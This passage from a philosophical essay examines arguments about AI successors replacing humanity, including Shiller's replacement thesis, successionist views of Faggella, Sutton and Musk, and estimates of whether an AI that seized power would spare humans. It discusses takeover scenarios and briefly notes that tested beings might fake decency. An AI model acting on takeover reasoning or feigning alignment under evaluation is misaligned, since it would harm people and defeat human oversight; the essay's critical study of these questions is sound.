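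People sometimes compare AIs to children, whom we allow to grow up different from us. Christiano thinks powerful corporations are a better comparison, because they can act without regard for most humans. Parents can be relaxed about their children's values partly because human biology already makes those values largely similar to their own.

Christiano then imagines engineers creating an AI by simulating Earth again and again until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They test whether its members are decent, especially whether they would hand control to another decent civilisation rather than risk extinction. If the members pass, the engineers show them the real world and let them run it. He bases this on the Golden Rule, since we might hope for the same treatment if we were in the simulation.

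Christiano thinks that moral value probably doesn't depend on the fine details of our civilisation. If he is right, a good future requires inheriting less from us than Yudkowsky thinks. But the simulated people in his plan have been through evolution and social life, which may have given humans sympathy and boredom, so their example offers little reassurance about a machine that went through neither. The plan could also fail if the simulated people realised that someone was testing them and pretended to be decent. And if simulated animals can feel, producing such a civilisation could involve an enormous amount of pain.

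Christiano still prefers an aligned AI, because it would give people more time to think before they did anything irreversible. He treats the good unaligned successor as a fallback in case alignment proves too hard.

### Moral facts and motives

Much of this disagreement depends on whether a goal can be mistaken in the way a belief can. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that when you have a wrong belief, "reality hits back". If the pi machine were wrong about the strength of steel, it would learn this when its towers fell down, but no similar failure would correct it if it were wrong to want digits of pi.

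Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's outlook "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. As Stafiniak and Claude summarise his reasoning, if a perfect God had made the world, everything in it would be as it should be, even when we couldn't see why. Without God, nothing guarantees this, and since intelligence is itself a product of nature, nothing guarantees that more of it leads to anything good.

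*Moral realists*, such as Lewis, believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so an intelligent enough agent might discover them. Carlsmith is sceptical of the most popular version, which places moral facts outside nature, because it is unclear how a human or machine inside nature could detect them.

The *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom named, is the claim that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, so an agent that knew the moral facts might still ignore them. A pickpocket, for example, can know that theft is wrong and still steal. Some philosophers reply that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive to avoid it. Even if they are right, the pi machine could predict exactly what a good person would say without making any sincere moral judgements itself.

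Stafiniak and Claude accept that the thesis may be true of intelligence but think it much less plausible for rationality, which they take to include evaluating one's own goals and recognising that others have a perspective. Recognising this helps, but it isn't obviously enough, since a skilled torturer understands other people's perspectives very well. Stafiniak and Claude also grant that a powerful optimiser might lack this kind of rationality altogether, so its builders couldn't count on it to correct a bad goal.

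*Anti-realists* deny that there are moral facts of this kind. Many hold that things have value only in relation to someone who values them. On this view, every loss is a loss from some standpoint, and turning the Earth into machinery is a great success from the pi machine's standpoint. Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values rather than others. Yudkowsky answered that we use those same values to judge how lucky it was, so it is unsurprising that the outcome looks lucky to us.

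Something can still be lost when everyone who could regret it is dead. A woman can care about what happens to her orchard after her death. If her heirs cut it down, that is bad by her values, even though she never finds out. In the same way, people alive now can call a planet of machines computing pi a terrible loss, even though nobody would be there to miss what was gone.

Realists and anti-realists therefore nearly agree about the conversion case. Most realists would say that something terrible has happened, whether or not the agent knows it. An anti-realist would say that it is terrible by almost every human's standards, and would be just as eager to prevent it. The anti-realist only denies that the agent has made a mistake by its own standards.

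The difference between realism and anti-realism has practical consequences in the replacement case. A realist thinks there is a correct answer, and that the machines might know it better than we do. They might see some cruelty in our lives as clearly as we see the cruelty of Greek slavery. An anti-realist thinks Anna and Tomás may both be right, because the outcome could be a loss by the values of Anna, who wanted there to be human families, and a gain by his. Arguing could still be worthwhile, since either of them might not have thought through what they care about. But if they still disagreed after doing so, there might be no further fact to show that one of them was wrong.

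Yudkowsky's argument affects the replacement case less directly. The machines in that case are conscious and flourishing by assumption, so they can't have lost everything that makes life good. But if he is even partly right, machines that engineers actually built would be less likely to be conscious and flourishing.

### Judging a successor

A successor's intelligence would not be evidence of its goodness, though people who met one would be tempted to treat it that way. If a machine proves theorems no human can follow, that shows only its skill at mathematics. Carlsmith finds an extreme form of this mistake in the writer Nick Land, who comes close to admiring whatever wins the competition for power. Carlsmith asks whether that admiration would survive if the winner were self-replicating goo that was eating your mother.

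An observer could just as easily dismiss a successor because it seemed alien. A medieval monk in a jazz club might have heard only noise and missed how closely the musicians were listening to one another. It would be better to ask about the few things whose loss would be hardest to make up for, such as whether the successors feel anything, whether they care about one another, and whether their discoveries and friendships are real. An observer could learn a good deal about these without understanding any of the successors' customs.

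The successors' approval of their own values would be poor evidence that those values kept what matters. Carlsmith points out that if a horrible mistake filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that nobody had interfered with their values. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a milder possibility, in which people engineer their own preferences and their children's so that they are delighted with mediocre lives. Complaints would be more informative than praise, because someone designing a contented population would have little reason to make its members dissatisfied.

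## Whether better successors would justify replacing humanity

Even if the machines in the replacement case can feel, care about one another, and have much better lives than ours, it isn't obvious that people should make way for them. A couple who learn that the family next door will be happier than their own don't usually decide to have no children and leave that family their house.

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that humanity should replace itself with better artificial successors. He starts from the ordinary belief that we shouldn't leave future generations a ruined planet, rather than from a theory about the destiny of the universe.

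### The case for stepping aside

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, the capacity for happiness, and free will in whatever sense humans have it. He also assumes that builders could fairly easily leave out our worst traits. A designed creature needn't grow old, long for things it can't have, give in to temptations it later regrets, or treat others cruelly. We do these things because evolution favoured ancestors who survived and had offspring, whether or not they were happy.

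He then adds the *Future Beneficence Principle*, under which we should make future lives much better whenever this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who will be there to live them. The last clause addresses a puzzle Parfit made famous. If a government burns all the coal it can, people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children than if it had conserved coal. Most of us think the policy is wrong, even though the people suffering from the heat two centuries later would never have existed without it and so can't complain that it made them worse off.

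Shiller calls the principle behind that judgement the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*. It forbids us to improve our own lives in ways that harm future generations far more than they help us. He argues that anyone who accepts it should accept the Future Beneficence Principle too. The idea that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them doesn't seem to separate the two principles when our choice determines who will exist, because the choice then doesn't lower any particular person's well-being. In such cases, a rule against lowering future well-being can only mean that we mustn't choose a worse-off population over a better-off one, which seems to be the same as requiring us to choose the better-off one. He also points out that nearly every policy with distant effects does some harm, so if benefits didn't count, we could adopt hardly any policy.

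The rest of the argument is short:

1. Human lives are much less good than lives could be.
2. We will be able to create artificial creatures whose lives are much closer to the best possible.
3. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and they would produce more well-being if they went to these creatures.
4. Making the change would cost us comparatively little.
5. So we should make it.

The conclusion is his *Artificial Replacement Thesis*, which says that we should then "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to our successors. (He finds a version that would also end all animal life about as plausible.)

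Shiller's proposal is less violent than the word "engineer" suggests. He doesn't defend forcing the change on living people, and nobody would have to commit suicide. One generation could have only artificial children, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have one another and their artificial children for company. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", and he leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, because people may have a right to decide what kind of children to have.

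### Three objections and an island

Imperfection may make our lives better, since a life without obstacles gives us little to be proud of. Shiller accepts that obstacles matter but replies that we could give the machines some, including gambling problems and unhappy love affairs, in whatever amount did them the most good. Humans are very unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already. We also don't teach our children to mismanage money so that they will appreciate being solvent later.

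A transhumanist would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting from scratch, because evolution didn't make our bodies easy to repair, and removing one fault may cause others. Even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. His reply is largely a forecast about engineering. If enhancing people became cheap, or if uploads were conscious and used as little energy as new machines, much of his argument would support transforming humans instead.

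Humans also add to the variety of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that designers could create far more varied creatures than humans, who mostly share the same kind of body and goals. He adds that it may be unfair to create someone with a worse life just to make the world more diverse. He also allows that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. This is a large concession, because it changes the question from whether humanity should end to how many humans there should be.

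None of these objections challenges the Future Beneficence Principle, which seems to me the weakest part of the argument. Suppose the people of an island inherit a tendency to be gloomy, while the mainlanders are cheerful and would enjoy the island more. If the islanders stopped having children and mainlanders moved in as the old people died, the island's future population would be much happier, and nobody would have died early. The principle seems to recommend this as long as the islanders didn't mind very much, but few of us would call it the decent thing for them to do.

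Shiller could reply that the difference between humans and the best possible machines would be far greater than the difference between gloomy and cheerful people. He could also say that the example disturbs us because people who have made such proposals in real life usually despised the people they wanted to replace. Both points are fair. But however happy the mainlanders are, and even if they are fond of the islanders, it still seems that the islanders would do nothing wrong by continuing to have children.

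### People who want a successor

Others reach similar conclusions with less argument. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes Moravec, who is less alarmed than many people because he sees future machines as our "mind children" and as "ourselves in more potent form". Parents expect their children to outlive them and inherit from them, but adopting a gifted child doesn't disinherit a parent's other children, and people who build machines may have human children too.

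Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, also compares AIs to children. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether a parent would want a button for switching off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Someone could agree with him about DNA and still object to killing people, which Shiller's proposal excludes.

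Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and AI market researcher, hopes for what he calls a *worthy successor*. In an article about one of his events, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines it as an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. People could hand over that decision and go on living, so the definition doesn't require human extinction, and the stewardship case could meet it.

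In September 2025 Faggella held a symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended and describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told them he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella remarked that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

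Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier is more cautious, saying in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* that few people hold it but that they have great influence. A guest list is weak evidence either way, because it can include people who disagree, as Carson had come to do.

Faggella said that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if AI could carry it further. But one torch can light another without going out, so his comparison supports ending humanity only if there isn't enough fuel for both. That is the premise about limited resources that Shiller states openly. The comparison also implies that people matter only as carriers of good experiences. But most of us think a happy afternoon is worth having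 because it is good for the person who has it.

### Musk's bootloader

In 2014 Elon Musk wrote that he hoped humans weren't just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026) opens with that post. On 5 October 2026 Musk used the comparison again, more cheerfully, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, found it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species.

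The post doesn't mention humans dying out. A computer doesn't normally delete its bootloader once the larger program is running, so the comparison, taken literally, fits the stewardship case at least as well as the replacement case.

Musk's other statements are mixed. Early in 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded from a long interview that Musk didn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk still warns about AI risks. Later in October he said that he couldn't see humans staying in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, and that he hoped AI would be nice to us, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre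 inteligencia artificial* (2026). In an interview on 1 December, he said he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). He seems to expect humans to lose control and may not mind that very much, but it is less clear that he wants them gone.

Replacing humanity is easy to confuse with giving AIs control, because the argument about control has become just as heated. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* describes a dispute in late November 2026 over "Handoverism", the idea of handing power to AIs. Critics accused Anthropic of planning such a handover, but Mowshowitz thinks it has no plan at all. Someone could favour a handover and reject Shiller's thesis, or accept his thesis and still want humans to make all the decisions until they die out.

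### Counting lives that haven't happened

The *total view* holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, whoever has it. On this view, the number of lives the future could hold matters enormously. In an early estimate from 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan assumed that humanity would last another ten million years, with a steady population and lives of about a hundred years. That is 100,000 successive lifetimes, and with roughly five billion people alive at a time, it comes to 500 trillion people.

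About eight billion people are alive now. If everyone died tomorrow, on the total view 62,500 future lives would be lost for every present death, assuming Sagan was right and those lives would have been worth living. The philosophers Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage accordingly wrote in 2013 that the worst thing about human extinction would be that there were no future generations, rather than the billions of painful deaths.

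*Longtermists*, who think that improving the far future is a moral priority, often cite a much larger number. If our descendants spread through the reachable universe and ran digital people on enormous computers, there could be at least 10^58 lives. Under the total view's rule, even a one in 10^48 chance of securing that future would be worth 10^10 lives, which is more than the number of people now alive. The estimate depends on several guesses, including that software can be conscious and that its owners would use it to create happy people. But the number of possible lives is so large that, even if these guesses are very doubtful, the expected value of that future can still outweigh the interests of everyone alive today.

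None of those 10^58 people would be *Homo sapiens*. People usually cite the figure to show how terrible it would be if AI destroyed us, but it supports the case for replacing us just as well. On the total view, an empty planet would be a disaster and a planet full of happy machines would be a triumph, almost regardless of what happened to humans.

On the total view, the successors wouldn't need to have better lives if there were enough of them. Suppose the same resources could support either ten billion humans with a well-being of 80 each on some scale, or a trillion machines with a well-being of 1 each, whose lives were barely worth living. The humans' total would be 800 billion and the machines' a trillion, so the machines would be the better outcome. Parfit called a conclusion of this kind repugnant. Shiller's thesis avoids this conclusion because it applies only when the new lives are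 significantly better.

Shiller's limit on force is harder to defend if one adopts the total view. The Future Beneficence Principle permits only a *comparatively* small sacrifice on our part, but almost any sacrifice is small compared with 10^58 lives. If people refused to step aside, the total view would imply that they should be forced to. Shiller doesn't say this, and he deliberately avoids committing to the total view. But a rule against coercion would then need another basis, such as people's rights, and total welfare alone gives no reason to respect those rights when violating them would increase it.

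The cosmic figures also weaken the case for taking the Earth. Our planet catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the 20 billion galaxies within reach contain perhaps a hundred billion stars each. If we divided the 10^58 lives equally among those stars, leaving the Earth its sunlight would reduce the total by less than one part in 10^30, so scarcity is a weak reason to take it. Yet a strict follower of the total view would still want that sunlight, because on these numbers it represents more than 10^27 lives.

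### Three views of extinction

Torres sorts views about human extinction by how they treat going extinct and being extinct. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Torres roughly holds this view, and Ines holds it too. On a *further-loss view*, humanity's absence can also be bad because of what would then never exist. *Pro-extinctionists* think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though nearly all condemn killing people to bring it about.

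| View | Conversion case | Replacement case |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the killing | Not bad, if the last people live well |
| Further loss, by the total view | Terrible, mostly because of future lives that never happen | Good, if the machines have more well-being in sum |
| Further loss, by what humans value and do | Terrible, because of both the killing and what dies with us | Bad, unless the machines carry on what matters |
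| Pro-extinctionism, in David Benatar's version | Terrible killing, followed by a better state | Good that humans stop having children, bad that they create new minds |

All of them condemn the agent in the conversion case. They disagree much more about the replacement case, and further-loss theorists also disagree about it among themselves. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He would presumably have withdrawn the charge if flourishing machines took the children's place. Jonas would still have condemned the refusal, because he thought that there must be human beings to bear responsibility.

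An equivalence theorist must consider how the last generation would feel before approving of the replacement case. The last humans would, in a sense, be living through the end of the world, and they might despair even if every machine treated them kindly. Shiller thinks this despair isn't inevitable, and he may be right, but his claim that we would lose little from the change depends on that.

Benatar would reject successionism without favouring humans, because he thinks coming into existence always harms the one who does so. On his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A machine that felt even a little pain would therefore have been better off if nobody had created it. He and Faggella might both accept the end of the human species, but Faggella wants the universe to contain more consciousness afterwards,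 while Benatar wants it to contain none.

### Preferring one's own kind

The physicist Max Tegmark remembers Google's co-founder Larry Page arguing at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, Futurism reports. Page accused Musk of being a "specieist", someone prejudiced in favour of his own species. Musk answered that yes, he was pro-human.

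The charge has some force, because people have used "they aren't like us" to excuse a great deal of cruelty. But *partiality*, giving extra weight to one's own kind, family or community because they are one's own, is not always a prejudice. A father who reads bedtime stories only to his own daughters isn't treating the other children on the street unfairly, though he would be if he stole their books.

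Bernard Williams defended partiality towards humans in his lecture "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006. He didn't think humans are more important than other creatures from any cosmic point of view, or that they need to be. He argued that our concern for people starts from our importance to ourselves. Samuel makes much the same point when she writes that value is always value to someone. Williams also disputed the comparison between this partiality and racism. Racists usually feel they have to justify their prejudice with a further claim, such as a false one about intelligence, whereas "she's a human being" already seems a good enough reason to pull someone out of a river.

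Williams ended with a story about aliens who are wise, fair and well-meaning, and who know our history. They conclude that this part of the universe won't improve until they have removed us. Some humans might find the aliens' reasoning sound and want to help. He thought the right question to ask them would be which side they were on.

Julian Savulescu replied in a 2009 chapter on what we would owe to beings more advanced than ourselves. He thinks that moral status depends on mental traits such as self-awareness and the ability to reason, so favouring humans because they are human is a prejudice like racism. Savulescu has also argued that parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Shiller borrows this idea and asks why the best child has to be biological.

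Savulescu has a point about Williams's question, "Which side are you on?" People also ask it of a white Southerner who testifies against a lynch mob, and loyalty is no excuse for siding with the mob. Williams could answer that loyalty to humans doesn't require us to mistreat anyone else. But his aliens want to remove us by force, so we can't tell from the story whether loyalty matters when nobody uses force.

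Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, imagines a fleet of aliens who plan to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He would want to stop them even if they were conscious, more advanced than us, and had hopes and dreams. He doesn't think this is speciesist, any more than it was racist for Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks the right to life, liberty and property settles the matter, and he would be most willing to accept successors who didn't replace us by force.

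Alexander also has conditions for the successors themselves. He hopes they would be conscious, distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and would have art, philosophy and curiosity. He doesn't expect such machines to appear by default. In 2026 he wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI for ever would leave humanity in a permanent childhood or an early grave, and Torres considers him a pro-extinctionist. That label seems too strong, because his earlier essay leaves open whether the future should be human, and his main demand is that nobody force the answer on us.

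The charge of prejudice is stronger if the machines already exist. If a conscious machine asks us not to switch it off, "you're only silicon" is a poor answer, and Savulescu's comparison with racism is apt. But machines that nobody has built yet can't be victims of prejudice. Anna doesn't exclude anybody or take anything from them by having a human daughter instead. Shiller would reply that the people who suffer from global warming can't complain either, because a different policy would have produced different people, and yet the policy is wrong. This is a good reply, but it means the objection to Anna's choice is that the world will contain less well-being. Shiller needs the Future Beneficence Principle to show that this makes her choice wrong, and calling her a speciesist doesn't strengthen that argument.

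### Wanting things to last

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a reason to keep humanity going that doesn't depend on loyalty to one's species. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he argues that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to continue. Someone who claimed to love a choir but didn't care whether it broke up next week probably wouldn't love it very much. Since singing, friendship, family parties and jokes are things humans do, anyone who values them has a reason to want humans to last.

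This kind of conservatism could apply even if something better were available. Regulars who love an old café may want it to stay open even if its replacement would have better coffee. The philosopher G. A. Cohen similarly argued that we should cherish the valuable things that exist, and not treat each as a place where a slightly more valuable thing could be. A machine that loved human choirs would have the same reason to keep them going, so the attitude isn't a prejudice in favour of one's own kind.

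Wanting a thing to last is usually one reason among several, however, and most of the regulars would give up their café if the city needed the site for a hospital. We can't tell from Scheffler's argument how much better a successor would have to be to outweigh this reason. It also isn't clear what has to last. Over fifty years, the choir can replace every singer and remain the choir its audience loves, so the machines in the replacement case might continue some of what we value if they sang our songs.

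John Danaher builds on this possibility in a 2018 paper on *artificial offspring*. Scheffler had imagined a world where everyone is infertile, so nobody dies early but no new people are born, and he thinks many projects would then seem pointless because they depend on others coming after us. Danaher agrees that what happens after our deaths gives meaning to our lives now, and he argues that artificial offspring could provide such a future, perhaps more reliably than biological children. On his account, creating them would be good for us as well as for them.

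Danaher's idea is appealing, but artificial successors could carry on only some human projects. A mathematician could be delighted that machines would continue her work. But a doctor trying to cure a children's cancer wants children to live, and replacing humanity would soon leave no children. Danaher's argument also gives much stronger reasons to create artificial offspring than to stop having human ones. If a long future gives our lives meaning, having both kinds of descendants should do so at least as well as having only artificial ones.

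### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit asks why successionism attracts people, and explicitly leaves aside whether it is true. He thinks that people who build AI are under strain because they know the arguments that it may be dangerous but also want to think of themselves as good. It is also sad to expect that machines will outdo one's work, and frightening to think about catastrophe. Believing that the end of humanity is noble or inevitable relieves these feelings and lets AI builders see themselves as heroes.

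According to Kulveit, successionists build their view from older ideas. They can take contempt for humans from misanthropic writers, the duty to widen our moral concern from the movements against racism, and the belief that history is on their side from almost any ideology. Social pressure then selects the versions people find most satisfying.

Kulveit's account is plausible, although he doesn't test it with interviews or surveys. Even if he is right, explaining why people believe something doesn't refute it. A student may believe that the Earth is round because she wants her teacher's approval, but her belief is still true. A commenter on the essay objected that one shouldn't psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. Shiller suspects that our attachment to our own existence biases us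 against his conclusion. He may be right, but this bias wouldn't prove his conclusion.

Explanations like this mainly help us judge how much weight people's opinions deserve as evidence. If Kulveit is right, the number of AI researchers who find successionism convincing is poor evidence for it, since many of them would be under the same strain. Likewise, the fact that the rest of us find it obvious that humans should continue is poor evidence that they should.

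### What each side has to give up

Shiller suggests three ways critics might disagree with him. They could deny that we can ever create artificial minds, or know that we have. He considers this objection reasonable but precarious, because better science might refute it and leave them without an answer to the moral question. They could claim that something about humans is irreplaceable, which is what Scheffler's conservatism amounts to. Or they could deny that we owe much to future generations, which he regards as an extreme view.

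Anna can instead accept that we have duties to whoever comes after us, including the duty not to leave them a ruined climate, but deny that we have a duty to make sure our successors are the happiest possible beings. She must then give up the Future Beneficence Principle as Shiller states it, and Savulescu's advice to parents. She also can't explain what was wrong with burning all the coal simply by comparing the total well-being of two possible populations. She might say instead that every generation has a claim on its predecessors to a habitable planet, whoever its members turn out to be.

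Tomás wants the machines to inherit the planet, but he promises that nobody will force people to step aside. He has to choose between that promise and the total view, on which only the sum of well-being matters, because under it he would have to break the promise whenever doing so produced more well-being. If people have a right to refuse, the total view isn't the whole of morality, and he can't assume that a better future outweighs their other objections. He also has to explain why humans must end at all, by showing that the Earth is too small for both and that the machines couldn't live elsewhere.

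Ines objects only to suffering and early deaths, so she can't condemn a peaceful replacement. She also can't argue for it by saying the machines would benefit. If nobody is worse off for never having existed, then on her view a planet where humans died out peacefully and left nothing behind would be no worse than one full of flourishing machines.

Even a convinced successionist could oppose every AI that companies are building today. Shiller's thesis applies only once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, and he assumes that we will be able to. Kulveit complains that people often defend the modest claim that some succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the successions we are likely to get would be good. He would prefer that humans first become much wiser, individually and together, and then decide whether to hand anything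 over.

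## What is lost or gained when the natural world is remade

Shiller treats the Earth as land, energy and raw materials that ought to go to whoever can live best on them. A superintelligence that cared about nobody's well-being might see the planet in much the same way, but it would use these resources for its own goal.

### Why an agent would want the biosphere

The pi machine can calculate more digits with more computers, which need matter and power. An agent that wants to make paperclips or prove theorems also benefits from more matter and power, so it could destroy forests without being hostile to them. A forest contains carbon, water and stored solar energy, and the agent gains by burning it whenever that releases more energy than it uses. The Sun offers vastly more energy than all the forests on Earth, but this doesn't protect them, because the agent can use both and still gains from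 the smaller source.

Living things, however, would give the agent little material. Their carbon weighs roughly a ten-billionth as much as the planet. Most of the danger to life comes from the side effects of what the agent would be doing nearby. Factories give off heat, and enough of them would boil the oceans. If the agent surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would go dark and freeze.

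Wolves and lynx returned to the land around Chernobyl after the reactor exploded in 1986 because people had left and nothing else had taken their place. A superintelligence would still be there after the last human died, and it would compete with plants for sunlight. This weakens the comfort some people take in the thought that nature would recover if humanity ruined itself.

The usual reply is that it could easily afford to leave the Earth alone. The planet's radius, *r*, is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance from the Sun, *d*, is about 150 billion metres. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere of radius *d*, and the Earth catches a disc of radius *r*. Its share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

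πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10^6 / 3 × 10^11)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to spare that light to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. Even with that much money, whether he pays depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

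The agent might have to give up more sunlight than this. The Sun is a wide disc in our sky, so the gap in the collectors would have to be much wider than the Earth for us to keep all our sunlight. If the collectors were as far from the Sun as Mercury is, the gap would be about one part in 70,000 of the shell. Unless the agent put more collectors further out to catch the light that missed the Earth, Arnault's equivalent bill would be more than two million dollars, which he could afford but would still need a reason to pay.

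The agent would let us keep our sunlight in exchange for goods only if we could use that light to make more of what it wanted than it could make itself. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't guarantee the weaker side an income it can live on, or even its land. When cars arrived, many owners sent their horses to slaughter because the horses' work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

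Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts that a completely indifferent agent would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth, but considers complete indifference unlikely. It estimates a chance of perhaps 85 per cent that an AI that had seized power would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive. The motive could come from the AI's own preferences, or from a deal with someone else who cared about humans. A slight motive might be enough, because preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually control. Only keeping people alive would mainly delay the AI's expansion, probably by less than a month.

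A slight motive could still fail if the agent were impatient, were racing against rivals, or never got round to something it cared about so little. The 85 per cent figure is also a guess, and one reader put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

These odds are for people, and the odds for wild nature are worse because preserving it takes more resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, which is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Redwood Research ranks keeping people as uploads as the least resource-intensive option, followed by keeping their bodies alive and then preserving the Earth. An agent that cared slightly about people could therefore boil the oceans and keep us in a shelter. The reverse is also possible, since an agent might kill people to stop them from building a rival and would have no such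 reason to kill whales.

Humans might also choose to use up the solar system themselves. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* is baffled by how casually people discuss dismantling the Sun, and expects that in any roughly democratic future most people would want to keep living on Earth in their bodies. If so, much of nature would survive because people like living here, which raises the question of what would be lost if no one were left to like it.

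### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined a man who has outlived everyone else and who, before he dies, kills every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Routley was attacking a principle he thought was central to Western ethics, which allows people to do as they wish provided they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. If "others" means other humans, the last man doesn't violate it. Routley thought the man plainly does wrong, and concluded that the principle was mistaken.

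The philosopher McShane describes a version in which the last person only has to push a button. If nature has value only because it serves human interests, it has none once humans are gone, and pushing the button is not wrong.

We might condemn the last man only because he seems to be a vandal. To address this, Routley added a second example, which Lamb (2018) quotes at length in *The Last Man*. Radiation has made everyone infertile, so the very large population now alive will be the last. They humanely kill every wild animal, empty the seas of fish, and turn the forests into quarries and plantations. They have respectable reasons, such as keeping everyone in work, or a belief that this is the way to salvation or perfection. Routley thought they behave badly too. The people in the upload case are in much the same position. They mean well, but they still destroy the forests, turning them into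 hardware for what they consider a more perfect life.

Moore had tried something similar in 1903. He imagined two worlds, one as beautiful as possible and the other a single heap of filth, neither of which anyone could ever see. He still thought it better that the beautiful one should exist, though he considered the value of unseen beauty negligible beside the value of someone's enjoying it. Lamb records that Moore later changed his mind, and by 1912 he doubted that anything could be good in itself unless it included some feeling.

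Don Mannison, an early critic, asked what Routley could say to people who don't share his reaction to the last man. Counting the people who do share it wouldn't show that they are right. Mannison himself held that nothing has value in a world without valuers. But Routley and Routley point out in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* that ordinary usage doesn't restrict words like "value" to human concerns, so defining them that way to support his claim would assume what it was supposed to prove.

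The example also mixes two kinds of loss. The last man kills animals that could have gone on living, and someone who cares only about creatures that feel can condemn him for that. Suppose instead that he is on an island with an ancient forest and no animals, and he sets fire to the forest an hour before he dies. Probably fewer people would be sure he does wrong. Many would still wish he hadn't, as they might if he burned the paintings in the Louvre. Routley's colleague Stanley Benn thought that if everyone were going to die next Christmas Day, the loss of great works of art at the same moment could reasonably be a further cause for regret.

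People can feel this regret without believing that values exist independently of anyone who values things. They can care now about a forest that nobody will see, just as the woman cares what becomes of her orchard. The last man example therefore doesn't refute an anti-realist like Mannison, but it does show that many people value living nature for more than its usefulness.

*Ecocentrism* goes further and holds that species, ecosystems and natural processes are valuable for their own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, the field began in the early 1970s by questioning human superiority and asking whether nature has value of its own. Some environmental ethicists, it adds, see no need for theories of nature's own value and prefer an enlightened concern for human interests. In 1974 the philosopher John Passmore argued that ordinary morality already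 condemns pollution and the destruction of ecosystems, because they injure our neighbours and descendants.

Today the two approaches usually lead to the same conclusions, since people need clean rivers and pollinating insects. That could change if a superintelligence could supply food, air and medicine without ecosystems. Passmore's argument would then justify protecting only the parts of nature that people enjoy, and perhaps not even those if a simulation were just as enjoyable.

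### Rebuilt and simulated forests

Mining companies sometimes promise to put a landscape back as they found it. In "Faking Nature" (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot assumed that a company could do this perfectly and argued that something would still be missing. He compared the result to a forged Vermeer. A collector who discovers the forgery has lost something even if she can't see any difference, because Vermeer didn't paint it. Elliot also imagined someone who treasures a delicate carving and then learns that it is made from the bone of a person killed for that purpose. The carving looks the same, but nobody would value it in the same way.

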